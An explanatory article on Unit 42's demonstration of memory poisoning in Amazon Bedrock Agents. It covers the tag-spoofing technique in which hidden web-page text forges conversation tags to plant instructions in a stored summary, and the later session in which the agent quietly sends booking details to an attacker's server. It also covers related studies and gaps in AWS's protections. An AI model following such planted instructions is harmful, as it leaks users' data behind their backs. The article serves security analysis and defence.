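# Unit 42's demonstration of memory poisoning in Amazon Bedrock Agents

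## How Amazon Bedrock Agents remember earlier sessions

In October 2025, Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a web page could plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. Their report, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, describes a travel assistant they built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). When the user came back to book a trip, the agent made the booking and also sent the booking details to a server standing in for an attacker's. Lu and Chen classify this as prompt injection, a wider problem in which an attacker uses deceptive text to make a language model do something unintended, rather than as a vulnerability in Amazon's platform.

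### Agents, tools and prompts

An agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by planning steps and calling tools. A tool is a function, such as one that searches for flights or fetches a web page. To build an agent on Bedrock Agents, a developer picks a model, writes instructions on what the agent is for, and defines its tools.

Danilo Poccia of AWS built a small flight-booking agent for the blog post that introduced the memory feature, *Agents for Amazon Bedrock now support memory retention and code interpretation (preview)*. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and its instructions were a single sentence listing the information needed to book a flight. It had two tools. One returned departure times for a pair of airport codes and a date, and the other took the same inputs plus a time and booked the flight.

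The model only reads and writes text. *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*, from AWS, describes the loop that the service runs around it. The service sends the model a prompt, which is all the text the model receives for that step. The model writes a short rationale and names a tool to call and the inputs for it. The service passes those inputs to the developer's code and adds the output to the prompt, and the model reads the longer prompt and chooses again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user or has to ask for missing information. In the log of Poccia's request for flights from London Heathrow to Rome Fiumicino on July 20, 2024, the model converted the airport names to the codes LHR and FCO before it called the search tool.

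The service builds each prompt by filling in a prompt template, a fixed text with placeholders for items such as the developer's instructions and the user's question. Different steps use different templates. The orchestration prompt guides the agent's planning and replies during a live session, while the summarization prompt contains a model's instructions for summarizing a finished session for storage in memory. A pre-processing prompt, used to have a model check the user's input first, is off by default according to AWS's *Advanced prompt templates*. Developers can rewrite any of these templates.

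Building prompts this way creates a security weakness. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as one long string. Tags and headings mark where each part came from, but they are also text, and nothing forces the model to treat only the developer's and user's parts as instructions. Models tend to give extra weight to the system part of a prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, but an attacker can try to overcome that tendency or, more effectively, get text into the system part. Unit 42 attributes the weakness to models following natural-language instructions without being able to tell reliably which input is malicious.

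In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a document, and a model that reads the content may follow them. Unlike in direct prompt injection, the attacker never types into the chat. Lu and Chen treat the problem as unsolved for language models in general.

By default, a Bedrock agent keeps context only within a session, which is one conversation that ends either explicitly or by a timeout. When the session ends, text injected by a hostile page drops out of the prompt, though anything the agent did during the session is not undone. Long-term memory lets the agent keep context across sessions.

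### One booking through the memory cycle

When memory is on, the developer's application sends two identifiers with each message. The session ID stays the same for one conversation, and the memory ID stays the same for all of a user's conversations. Poccia wrote a short Python script that sends both, and running it twice takes a harmless booking through the whole memory cycle.

On the first run, Poccia asked for a morning flight from LHR to FCO on July 20, 2024, and the agent replied that it had booked the 06:44. The script then sent a final message with a flag that closes the session. Without the flag, the session would have closed after an idle period that the developer sets, as it did in Poccia's earlier test in the AWS console. According to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, closing a session either way attaches it to the user's memory.

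Next, a model summarizes the session in the background, after the user has had an answer and quite possibly left. The summary can take several minutes to appear, according to AWS's *View memory sessions*. The timing matters for what Unit 42 did later, because nobody is in the conversation when the model writes the text that will go into memory. The user sees neither the prompt for this step nor its result.

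For Poccia's booking, the service stored five sentences of plain prose under the session's ID, with the session's start and end times, which were eleven seconds apart on July 9, 2024. The sentences record twice that the user wanted a morning flight on that route and date and that the assistant booked the 06:44. Poccia explains that they repeat themselves because a summary contains a general overview as well as the user's and the assistant's points of view, and a session this short gives a model little to put in them.

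A couple of minutes later, Poccia ran the script again with a new session ID and the same memory ID, and asked what date the flight was on. The flight tools were simulated and had no database, so the date existed only in the stored summary. The agent named the route and the date and asked whether they were correct.

Amazon Bedrock Agents loads the summaries stored under a memory ID into the orchestration prompt of each new session that uses that ID. It loads all of them, whether or not they are relevant to the new request. A summary about a flight to Rome is therefore in the prompt even when the user returns to ask about something else.

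### The default summarization prompt

Lu and Chen used AWS's default templates unchanged and reproduce them in full. The summarization prompt first instructs the model to summarize a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, sometimes supplied with earlier summaries for context. The model must write the summary in XML, a format that labels pieces of text by enclosing them in pairs of tags in angle brackets. Each topic in the summary has its own tags, and the model must include *at least* two topics, user goals and assistant actions. This wording allows further topics under any name.

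| Order in the prompt | Content | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, the required topics and the XML format | AWS, or the developer who edits the template |
| 2 | Summaries of earlier sessions, inside their own tags | A model, at the end of those sessions |
| 3 | Transcript of the session, inside conversation tags | The user, the agent and its tools |
| 4 | Further guidelines on format and detail | AWS, or the developer who edits the template |

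The transcript in the third row includes each tool call and its output as well as the chat that the user saw. If the agent fetched a web page, the transcript contains the text of that page. Text from an outsider can therefore appear between two blocks of genuine instructions, separated from them only by the conversation tags. These tags have the same name for every customer who keeps the default, and an attacker can type them into a web page, as Unit 42 did.

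The guidelines on detail come after the transcript. One is to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation." The model is also supposed to include everything the user specified in the request and the parameters the assistant used in its actions. This is sensible for a travel agent, whose summaries need details such as the departure time. But it encourages the model to keep details, and the template has no instruction to leave out anything from tool output. Its only restrictions on topics are that user goals may cover only user matters and assistant actions only assistant matters. The template also has no warning that the transcript might contain instructions the model should ignore.

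Because earlier summaries go into the prompt for the next one, a detail could in principle pass from summary to summary and outlast the session it came from. The prompt asks the model to summarize only the current conversation, so this would happen only if the model strayed somewhat from its task. Lu and Chen do not report testing this.

### Where the summaries go

The default orchestration prompt is longer. Its system part begins with the developer's description of the agent, followed by general rules. Before each action, the model must write out its reasoning by answering seven questions, including what the user's goal is and which action comes next. It must follow its plan step by step and never reveal its tools. Near its end, the system part has three placeholders for memory: general guidelines on using it, the stored summaries, and guidelines on acting on what the summaries contain.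 The user's message comes after the system part.

A model's notes on past conversations appear in the system part of the prompt, alongside the developer's instructions. Lu and Chen consider this important because models often give that part priority over what the user types.

AWS's *Use placeholder variables in Amazon Bedrock agent prompt templates* gives the default wording of the two sets of guidelines. The model should use memory only to recall information relevant to the current request, such as the values it needs for a tool call. It must not assume that a recalled value is right, and must ask the user to confirm it before calling a function, which is why Poccia's agent checked the date. It must also not disclose anything about how its memory works.

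These rules treat memory as a store of facts that may be outdated or wrong. They work well enough for an error such as a misremembered airport, but they don't cover remembered text that is itself an instruction. It is unclear whether every agent receives this exact wording. AWS lists the three placeholders only for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, but all three appear in the template that Lu and Chen reproduce, and their agent ran on Amazon's Nova Premier.

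### Settings, access and the status of the service

Memory is off until the developer enables it. According to AWS's *Enable agent memory*, the service deletes the summary after 30 days by default, and the developer can set this period to between 1 and 365 days. Even with memory on, the service does not store a message that the application sends without a memory ID.

The developer can also cap the number of recent sessions, but AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what the cap does. The setup instructions describe it as the number of sessions to store, while the reference for CloudFormation, AWS's tool for defining cloud resources in code, describes it as the number of summaries to include in the prompt. Either way, a summary stops reaching the model once enough newer sessions replace it, which for a frequent user could be well before the retention period ends.

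Developers are partly responsible for keeping users' memories separate, because the service stores each summary under whatever memory ID the application sends. Lu and Chen gave each user a different ID so that a poisoned memory would affect only the person who had opened the malicious page.

Developers can read the stored summaries in the AWS console or through an API call. They can also delete them with the `DeleteAgentMemory` call, which takes a memory ID and has a field for a session ID. Both actions require AWS credentials. A customer chatting with a travel assistant doesn't have these, so they can read or delete the summaries only if the developer has built a way to do it.

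AWS launched Bedrock Agents in November 2023. In 2026 it renamed the service Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, and on July 30 it closed the service to new customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, accounts that had used the service in the previous twelve months can still run and create agents, while any other account gets an error when it tries to create one. The service will get no new features or models, but AWS has not planned an end date or set a deadline for customers to leave. It recommends moving to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its newer platform for agents. AgentCore also has long-term memory, and its managed version has memory on by default.

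## How a web page planted instructions in the agent's memory

Lu and Chen built a travel assistant that could book, look up and cancel trips, and read outside web pages. It ran on Nova Premier v1, which AWS had introduced as its most capable model for complex tasks. Lu and Chen kept the default templates, kept each user's memory separate, and did not enable Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which are optional filters that check text and can block it. They describe this as a minimally protected configuration.

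In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker has no access to the system and never exchanges a message with the agent. The attacker can only put up a web page and persuade a user to give the agent a link to it. That may not take much persuasion, since asking a travel assistant to look at a travel guide is an ordinary request.

Chen and Lu first presented the attack in *Breaking AI Agents* (2025), a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec on July 1, three months before the written report. The talk's abstract lists manipulation of an agent's persistent memory among its findings. Conference Intel's AI-written summary of the talk (2025) describes the same route through a malicious web page and the tags of the summarization prompt.

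The written report divides the attack into seven steps. The attacker's text moves through several places, and its influence depends on where it is.

| Step | What happens | Where the attacker's text is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker prepares a web page with hidden instructions | On the web page |
| 2 | The attacker sends the user a link to the page | On the web page |
| 3 | The user gives the link to the agent | On the web page |
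| 4 | The agent fetches the page | In the orchestration prompt, as tool output |
| 5 | After the session ends, a model summarizes it | In the summarization prompt, and then in memory |
| 6 | A new session loads the summary | In the system part of the orchestration prompt |
| 7 | The agent sends the user's data to the attacker's server | In the system part of the orchestration prompt |

### An ordinary first session

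The page that Lu and Chen prepared was a summer vacation guide to five U.S. national parks, listing the airports near each park and their distances. Below the guide, the page's HTML contained text that a browser would not display, so a person who opened the link would have seen only the guide. The agent's page-reading tool returned the hidden text along with the guide.

In the published example, the user asked the agent to look at the guide. The agent fetched it and replied with flight times from Washington, D.C. to the parks. The reply did not mention the hidden instructions, and the agent did nothing else unusual.

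The model had nevertheless received the hidden text, because tool output goes into the orchestration prompt during a live session. Lu and Chen explain that they had aimed the text at the summarization prompt, and that the model left the instructions out of its reply because they were unrelated to the user's question. The default templates help explain why the same text could work in one prompt and not the other. The text imitated the conversation tags that surround the transcript in the summarization prompt. The default orchestration prompt has no such tags, so the imitation had nothing to interfere with there.

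This made the attack harder to catch than an ordinary prompt injection, which has to make the agent misbehave while the user is still talking to it. Anyone who read this chat afterwards would have seen the agent answer a sensible question sensibly.

### Forging the end of the transcript

After the session ended, the service filled in the summarization prompt, mostly with text from AWS, the user or a model. The prompt also included the result of the tool call, which contained the fetched page. Unit 42 identifies this result as the only input in the prompt that the attacker controls.

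The result field is the only place where the attacker can put several paragraphs of exact text, which matters when copying a template's tags. The attacker also chooses the link, which appears in the user's request and in the tool call, but a link is short and visible to the user. The content of the page affects the agent's reply too, but the agent writes that reply in its own words.

The attacker also has to know those tags. This is easy if the victim's agent uses a default template, because AWS lets developers view prompt templates in its console. The attacker could read the default in their own agent, without access to the victim's.

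An attacker who knows the tags still has to get the model to follow an instruction rather than summarize it. Everything on the page arrives inside the transcript, which the model is told to summarize, so a model reading the prompt correctly would summarize the instruction too. Lu and Chen got around this by making the transcript seem to end early. They used two forged tags to divide the text into three parts, as in this skeleton of the filled-in prompt, where a placeholder stands for the instruction.

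| Text, in order | Who supplied it | How the attacker wants the model to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening conversation tag | Template | The transcript begins |
| **Part one:** the user's request, the tool call and the visible travel guide | User, agent and web page | Transcript |
| Forged closing conversation tag | Web page | The transcript ends |
| **Part two:** INSTRUCTION PLACEHOLDER | Web page | Part of the template's own instructions |
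| Forged opening conversation tag | Web page | Another transcript begins |
| **Part three:** an invented exchange that repeats the placeholder | Web page | Transcript |
| The agent's real reply about the parks | Agent | Transcript |
| Closing conversation tag | Template | The other transcript ends |

Part one contains what the user and the agent really did, followed by the harmless travel guide. The attacker adds only the tag at the end.

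A model that treats this tag as real will read part two as outside the conversation, where the template's instructions are. The default template's own guidelines on detail also come after the closing tag, so more instructions there would not look out of place. Lu and Chen also wrote their instructions in the template's XML-like syntax so that they would blend in.

Part three is an invented conversation between a user and an agent that repeats the instructions. According to Lu and Chen, the repetition makes the model more likely to include them in the summary. The default template probably helps too, since it includes a rule that the model must never forget a detail of the conversation. Even if the model did not follow part two as an instruction, it might still record part three as something the user and the agent had discussed.

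The forged opening tag has another effect, which the report does not discuss. It pairs with the template's real closing tag, which comes after the agent's reply, so the whole prompt looks like two conversations with some instructions between them. Without the forged tag, the real closing tag would close a conversation that had apparently already ended, and the prompt would look broken.

AWS had described this kind of trick before it launched memory for Bedrock Agents. AWS's *Prompt engineering best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks on modern LLMs* (2025), which dates from March 2024, calls it tag spoofing. An attacker wraps malicious instructions in common tags so that the model treats them as part of the original template. The guide recommends tags that an attacker cannot predict, but the default summarization template does not use them.

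### Why a model accepts forged tags

When an ordinary program reads an XML document, developers have standard ways to keep inserted text from changing the document's structure. But a language model has to infer from the text itself where one speaker stops and another starts.

Two papers from 2026 examine how models decide where a piece of text came from. Both concern the roles that chat software attaches to messages, such as system, user and tool, so they apply to the summarization prompt only by analogy.

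Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigned to each piece of text. In one test, they labeled passages that the open model gpt-oss-20b would normally treat as its own reasoning as a user's message. The writing style outweighed the label, and the classifier still gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being the user's text.

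This kind of confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, and grouped them by how strongly the model mistook the injected text for another role. The success rate was 2% in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. In a separate experiment, they planted fake reasoning written in the target model's style, which succeeded 61% of the time. When they rephrased the same arguments to remove that style, the rate fell to 10%. The template-like syntax of part two therefore probably helped the attack, although Lu and Chen do not report testing their text without it.

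Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models keep track of who said what using both the content of a message (its meaning and style) and its structure (the markers around it). Attacks that faked both misled every model they tested, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Unit 42's hidden text also faked both, with an invented exchange for content and forged tags for structure.

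The summarization prompt is in one respect an easier target than the chats in that study. Chat software marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens, which are units of text that nobody can produce by typing. A typed imitation reaches the model as ordinary characters, so a model could always tell real boundaries from fake ones, but Edelman and colleagues show that models often fail to. The conversation tags in AWS's template are ordinary text, so a forged tag can be identical to a real one. The model can then detect the forgery only from context, such as the odd placement of the first closing tag in the middle of a tool result.

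### An invented topic in the summary

Most of the resulting summary was accurate. It recorded the user's interest in the park recommendations and the travel times the assistant had estimated, under the two topics the template requires. But it also had an extra topic, "validation goal", which contained the attacker's instructions.

The template permits additional topics, and the attacker's text would have fitted poorly under the two required headings. The name "validation goal" also suits the attack because it sounds like a routine check that a developer wanted the agent to run on each booking. Lu and Chen present it as one example of a made-up topic, so other names might have worked as well.

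The service saves every topic in a summary to memory, so it saved this one too. After that, the instructions would have stayed in memory even if the attacker had taken the web page down.

Once saved, the text was also no longer marked as coming from outside. In the first session, it had arrived as the result of a tool call, which at least identified it as external. In memory, it was part of a model-written summary of the user's own conversation, under a heading in the same format as the genuine ones. That format does not show whether a topic came from the user or from a stranger's web page.

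### The later booking

Several days later, the user returned to book a trip. The agent booked a flight from Washington, D.C. to Kalispell, Montana, for July 15, 2025, so the user could visit Glacier National Park, one of the parks in the guide. It confirmed the booking as usual, and the user had no reason to suspect a problem.

The system part of the orchestration prompt for this session included the stored summary, with the validation goal ahead of the user's goals. For the family of models that Lu and Chen used, AWS's *User Guide for Amazon Nova* confirms that instructions in the system prompt supersede those in the user's messages and continue to apply on every turn. Developers want this because it lets them set rules that a user can't talk the model out of. But it also meant that the attacker's text, which should have had no authority as tool output, now had the highest priority and could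 override the requests of the person whose trip the agent was booking.

The way the agent plans may have made the attack more effective. In its default memory guidelines, AWS instructs the model to extract relevant data from memory before it makes a plan. If Lu and Chen's agent received that wording, the attacker's instructions were among the first things it was supposed to consult. The prompt may also have included the rule about confirming recalled values with the user, but the agent still transferred the data without the user seeing any sign of it.

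Lu and Chen publish part of the agent's log from the session. In its first message, the agent wrote a plan for the request that included steps taken from the attacker's instructions. The default template has the model follow its plan step by step, so the model was meant to complete the planted steps too.

In the next message, the agent sent out the user's booking information through `scrape_url`, the tool it had used to read the travel guide. A web address can end with pieces of data called query parameters. The agent put the booking details into the query parameters of an address on the attacker's domain and used the tool to fetch that address. Fetching a page sends the full address to the server, so the attacker's server received the details regardless of how it responded.

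A page-reading tool can also send information out if the agent can choose any address and write anything into it, so the attack needed no special tool for sending data. A developer might reasonably think of such a tool only as a way to bring information in. The chat showed only the agent's reply, so the user saw a booking confirmation and not the request to the attacker's server.

In its list of steps, Unit 42 describes the stolen data as the user's conversation history, but the log in its published example records only the theft of booking information from one later session. The poisoned summary remained in memory after that session and, under the service's normal behavior, would have loaded again the next time the user returned.

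## What the demonstration establishes and what later tests add

Lu and Chen showed with one example that the whole attack can work, from the hidden text on a web page to the stolen booking details. Unit 42 published neither a success rate nor the number of attempts behind the example, so it does not establish how often the attack would succeed.

Lu and Chen tested a single, minimally protected setup. They did not compare models or report a run with protections on, so their results neither support nor contradict AWS's view that Guardrails is effective against the attack.

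Unit 42 tested the attack only through a web page, but names documents, third-party APIs and user-generated content as other channels. This extrapolation is reasonable because text from a document reader would appear in the same field of the transcript as text from a web page. But some tools shorten or reformat what they return, which could damage the forged tags.

The published log also does not show the theft of conversation history that Unit 42 describes. That larger theft is plausible, because the prompt holds summaries of the user's earlier sessions and the agent can write anything from its prompt into a web address. But the agent could have sent only those summaries, not the full text of the earlier sessions.

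Lu and Chen's explanation of why the payload worked is also partly inference, since they report no trial without the forged tags. Dabirsiaghi's *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports a similar comparison for coding agents, which summarize their own conversation when it grows too long. In an open-source agent called pi, the model recorded a planted approval as the user's own instruction 87% of the time when a forged user label preceded it, and 6% of the time without the label. The forged tags therefore probably mattered in Unit 42's attack as well.

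### How long a poisoned summary lasts

An injected instruction is persistent if it reaches the model in a session that starts after the original one has ended, without the attacker supplying it again. An ordinary injection from a web page is not persistent, because the user would have to open the page again for it to return. In Unit 42's attack, the instruction reached the model in a later session after the user had opened the page only once.

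The definition covers only whether the instruction is in the prompt. The model may still ignore it in a given session.

Suppose that a user opens the page on day 0 and the developer keeps the default retention period of 30 days.

| Day | What happens | Where the instruction is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads the page, the session ends, and a model summarizes it minutes later | In the session's prompt as tool output, then in memory |
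| 4 | The user books a flight | In the system part of the prompt |
| 12 | The attacker takes the page down | Still in memory |
| 20 | The user asks about something unrelated | In the system part of the prompt |
| 30 | The service deletes the summary | Gone |

The developer can end this earlier by clearing the memory. The cap on recent sessions, which AWS's sample configuration sets to five, can also end it earlier. With that setting, the poisoned summary would load into the next five sessions before newer summaries replaced it. That would take less than a week for a daily user, but for a weekly user the retention period would run out first, after the summary had loaded four times. With 365-day retention and a cap too high to matter, it would load 52 times for the weekly user.

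### Whether later summaries could repeat the instruction

The timeline applies only if the instruction stays in its original summary. If a model copied it into a newer summary, the copy would start a new 30-day period, and for a regular user the instruction might never expire. Lu and Chen did not test this, so what follows is an inference from the default templates.

The summarization prompt describes the earlier summaries to the model as its own previous work. If the model saw a "validation goal" topic in them, it might stray from its task and add the same topic to the new summary for consistency.

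When the agent follows the injected instructions, it could also carry the attacker's address into later summaries, even if the model summarizes exactly as instructed. Each time the agent sends data to the attacker, the transcript records a tool call containing that address. Because the template calls for the parameters of each action, a faithful summary would mention the request to the attacker's server. This would be a record of the request rather than an instruction to repeat it, but a model planning the next booking might mistake it for the usual procedure.

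In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found this kind of spread in five open-source memory systems. They placed one poisoned tool output in a series of sessions and tracked whether later sessions retrieved the original entry or entries that had picked up the poison afterwards. The poison spread even though their software kept retrieved memories out of the record each system used to write new ones, which stopped systems from copying directly from what they had loaded. Among later sessions that retrieved any poisoned memory, between 18% and 40% retrieved at least one of the newer entries, depending on the system. Bedrock's default template has no such separation, which if anything gives the poisoned text more ways to spread.

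Some evidence also suggests that repeated summarizing does not remove planted text. Dabirsiaghi had models re-summarize poisoned conversations several times. In the coding agent pi, the planted claim was present in 72% of test runs in both the first and last rounds. This result is only loosely comparable to Bedrock, because a coding agent has discarded the conversation and has to carry its old summary forward, whereas Bedrock stores a separate summary for each session.

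### Whether this is a flaw in Bedrock

Unit 42 states that the attack is "not a vulnerability in the Amazon Bedrock platform" but a case of prompt injection, which nobody has solved. The attack did not break any access control, which supports this claim. The service stored and loaded summaries as its documentation describes, and the model failed to distinguish an instruction from data, a failure also found in models in many other products.

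That explains why a model would follow a stranger's text, but how easily the text got into the system part of the prompt depended on choices AWS made. AWS used fixed conversation tags against its own guidance, left the list of topics open, and placed the summaries next to the developer's instructions.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, cite Unit 42's attack as a real-world example of the risk. They sort the weaknesses behind such attacks into three layers: the model, the prompts and the system around them. In their scheme, summarizing without separating trusted from untrusted sources is a weakness of the prompts, and storing the summary without checking it is a weakness of the system. On this view, improving the model is only one possible remedy.

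Dabirsiaghi has the best evidence that software design matters. He planted the same false approval in nine coding agents and ran each one's summarization with the same three models, 15 times per agent. Five of the agents join the conversation into one string and mark the speakers with text labels. In these, the model recorded the approval as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of runs. The model never did so in the other four, which keep each message's role in a separate data field that an attacker cannot type into. Bedrock's summarization prompt resembles those of the five agents that failed because it puts the conversation between text tags, but Dabirsiaghi did not test it.

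Keeping the roles separate did not always keep the planted text out of the summary. The command often remained, but it was recorded as something the agent had read in a document. A design like this preserves the origin of a memory, but a separate mechanism is still needed to handle memories from untrusted sources.

Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS secures the infrastructure and the Bedrock service, and customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection in their applications, according to AWS's *Prompt injection security*. AWS compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a search box. AWS supplies a secure database, and the customer has to write code that handles the search box safely. By the same reasoning, the developer of a travel agent would be responsible for preventing memory poisoning, because the developer chose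 to turn memory on, gave the agent a tool that reads any web page, and could have edited the template.

The comparison with SQL injection is weakest where this attack succeeded. In SQL injection, the customer's code joins the attacker's text to a command, whereas here AWS's service inserted the web page into AWS's template after the session had ended. The same AWS page advises customers to avoid handling input by joining strings, but that is essentially how the service fills in the default template. To follow this advice, a developer would have had to replace a ready-made part of AWS's product.

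Unit 42's statement describes the platform's access controls fairly but is less convincing about its defaults. Unpredictable tags and a closed list of topics would have made this payload harder to write, but would not have ended memory poisoning, which researchers have since achieved in systems built quite differently.

### Success rates on other systems

Four studies from 2026 measured how often memory poisoning works. None tested Bedrock Agents, so they cannot supply the success rate Unit 42 left out.

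Of the later tests, *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in purpose to Unit 42's attack. Piet and colleagues built an email assistant and had it read one malicious email, which planted an instruction in its memory. The user then held 100 harmless sessions before mentioning something private, such as income or a medical condition. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed that information to the attacker. The researchers tried four ways of giving the assistant a memory.

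| How the memory works | Success with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps a list, all of which loads into the system prompt | 85% | 15% |
| A separate model extracts facts, and the system retrieves relevant ones | 80% | 85% |
| The system retrieves relevant pieces of old conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Old conversations stay in the prompt until they no longer fit | 100% | 60% |

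Bedrock shares features with the first two rows, since a separate model writes the memories and all of them load into the system part. The success rates do not decline steadily as harmless sessions accumulate, which supports the idea that a stored instruction can still work after intervening sessions. However, these rates are for a well-prepared attacker. Before the final test on new conversations, an automated search rewrote the email for each topic and type of memory, using information about the assistant's system prompt and tools.

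*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document makes an assistant store a false memory about the user that affects a later conversation. The paper tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's goal, and found that success depended heavily on how the payload was prepared. In one arrangement, a separate program watched the conversation and decided what to store, somewhat as Bedrock's summarizer does. A payload that fabricated a user review, adapted from an earlier attack that used hidden web page text, got the false memory stored at most 5.4% of the time. A payload that a language model had refined through repeated trials succeeded between 5.5% and 86.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model and DeepSeek V4-Pro the least. A hand-written text like Unit 42's might therefore fail on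 many newer models, but a determined attacker would keep refining it.

Storing a memory is also only part of an attack. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the stages, attacks meant to make the agent take some action succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases if the user's later request was related to the planted memory, and in at most 5% if it was unrelated. Much of that drop occurred because the system usually did not load memories unrelated to the request. Bedrock Agents lacks this accidental protection because it loads every summary within its limits. But models also tended to ignore unrelated memories that they did receive, which would help on Bedrock too. Unit 42's attack avoided the problem by planting an instruction about bookings in the memory of a travel-booking agent.

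Dash and colleagues tested summarization as part of a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. Their attack repeated a malicious claim across the agent's inputs so that the summarizer would treat it as important, much as part three of Unit 42's payload repeated the instruction. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the claim entered memory 45% of the time in the agent OpenClaw and 85% of the time in Hermes. Once in memory, it affected a later session 11% of the time in OpenClaw and 70% in Hermes. Overall, the attack worked from start to finish about 5% of the time in OpenClaw and nearly 60% in Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in later sessions to how the agents load memory. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to, while Hermes puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, as Bedrock Agents does.

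Yang and colleagues tested conditions closer to a single careless exposure. With untuned payloads and the model GPT-5.6 Luna, one poisoned tool output led to at least one attack in a later session in 15% to 46% of runs. Tuning the payloads raised this to between 30% and 71%. Four of the five memory systems stored the poison almost every time, so the large differences came from whether the system later retrieved it and whether the model then followed it.

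### AgentCore and attempts in real use

In *Inside the Agent Stack*, the security company Zenity attacks the platform that AWS now recommends in place of Bedrock Agents. In the scenario, an insider connects a malicious tool server to the gateway where a company's agents find their tools. After leaving the company, the insider changes one of the tools so that its output poisons the long-term memory of an agent on the company's public website. The planted instructions make the agent encrypt new sales leads with the insider's key.

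Zenity Labs' demonstration extends Unit 42's finding to AgentCore and to a different channel, but the attacker starts with far more access than someone who can only publish a web page. The malicious server also stayed connected, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from memory and how much from fresh injections. Zenity Labs gives no success rate. It does identify a risk that Unit 42 deliberately excluded by giving each user a separate memory. AgentCore divides memory into namespaces, and AWS publishes guidelines for setting them up but does not enforce those guidelines. If a developer sets up the namespaces badly, one poisoned memory can affect every user.

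Outside the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison AI memory for advertising. Its researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Many were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software made it easy to add such buttons to a website.

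The technique is cruder than Unit 42's because the instruction arrives as the user's own message. It needs no forged tags, and anyone who reads the filled-in request can see it. The figure of 50 refers to distinct prompts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. Microsoft found the effect varied between assistants and over time. Every sender was a real business promoting itself, and none of the prompts Microsoft published is designed to steal data.

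## AWS's recommended protections and whether they cover this attack

Lu and Chen discussed their findings with Amazon before publication. According to Unit 42, Amazon's representatives welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate with existing Bedrock features. They said that Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is effective when the developer applies its prompt-attack policy, a filter for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Unit 42 repeats this view in its conclusion and adds the default pre-processing prompt as another built-in protection.

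Unit 42 doesn't report testing either filter, but a filter can only stop text it receives, and AWS's documentation is fairly clear about what each one receives.

### Where the built-in checks run

A guardrail can check for prompt attacks, harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data, and it can block the text or mask parts of it. The service runs a guardrail automatically once a developer attaches it to an agent. The pre-processing prompt covers only the user's input, though developers can add their own categories to that prompt.

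In *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a 2025 guide to defending agents against indirect prompt injection, Hina Chaudhry and three colleagues at AWS list four places that need protection: the user's input, tool input, tool output and the agent's final answer. They explain that an attached guardrail checks the user's input and the final answer, but that the service does not pass tool input or output through it.

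In Unit 42's attack, the hidden instructions arrived as tool output and the booking details left as tool input.

| Text | What it contained in the attack | Attached guardrail | Pre-processing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's first request | A link to the travel guide | Checks it | Checks it |
| Output of the page-reading tool | The guide and the hidden instructions | Does not check it | Does not check it |
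| Agent's reply | Flight times to the parks | Checks it | Does not check it |
| Summarization prompt and summary | The hidden instructions | Not documented | Does not check it |
| User's later request | An ordinary booking | Checks it | Checks it |
| Input to the page-reading tool | The attacker's address and the booking details | Does not check it | Does not check it |
| Agent's confirmation | An ordinary confirmation | Checks it | Does not check it |

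Apart from the link, the two checks receive only harmless content, so a model asked whether a guide to national parks is safe to read would probably approve it.

The guardrail's coverage does not appear to have changed since. AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* still describes an agent's guardrail as applying to prompts sent to the agent and responses it returns. AWS doesn't say on this page or in the 2025 guide whether the service screens the summarization call, and neither does Unit 42.

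Even if the service ran a guardrail on that call, the prompt-attack filter might not examine the web page. A developer's instructions and an attacker's can look alike, so the filter relies on tags to identify text that came from a user. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the filter ignores prompt attacks in untagged text when the model is run with `InvokeModel`, a basic call for running a model, or its streaming version. If the service used one of these calls, it would have to tag the transcript as untrusted for the filter to check it.

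The same design is a problem in the later session because the tags are partly meant to keep the filter from checking the developer's system prompt, and by then the attacker's instructions are in the system part. AWS's guide advises developers to tag any text derived from external sources, including earlier model output, as user input. A stored summary fits that description, but the guide does not explain how to tag one when the service assembles the prompt.

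Attaching a guardrail and turning on the pre-processing prompt would therefore probably not have stopped Unit 42's attack. AWS's position is easier to defend if its representatives meant that developers should also run the filter on tool output, as the guide recommends, but Unit 42's account of the position does not mention this step.

### Checking tool input and output

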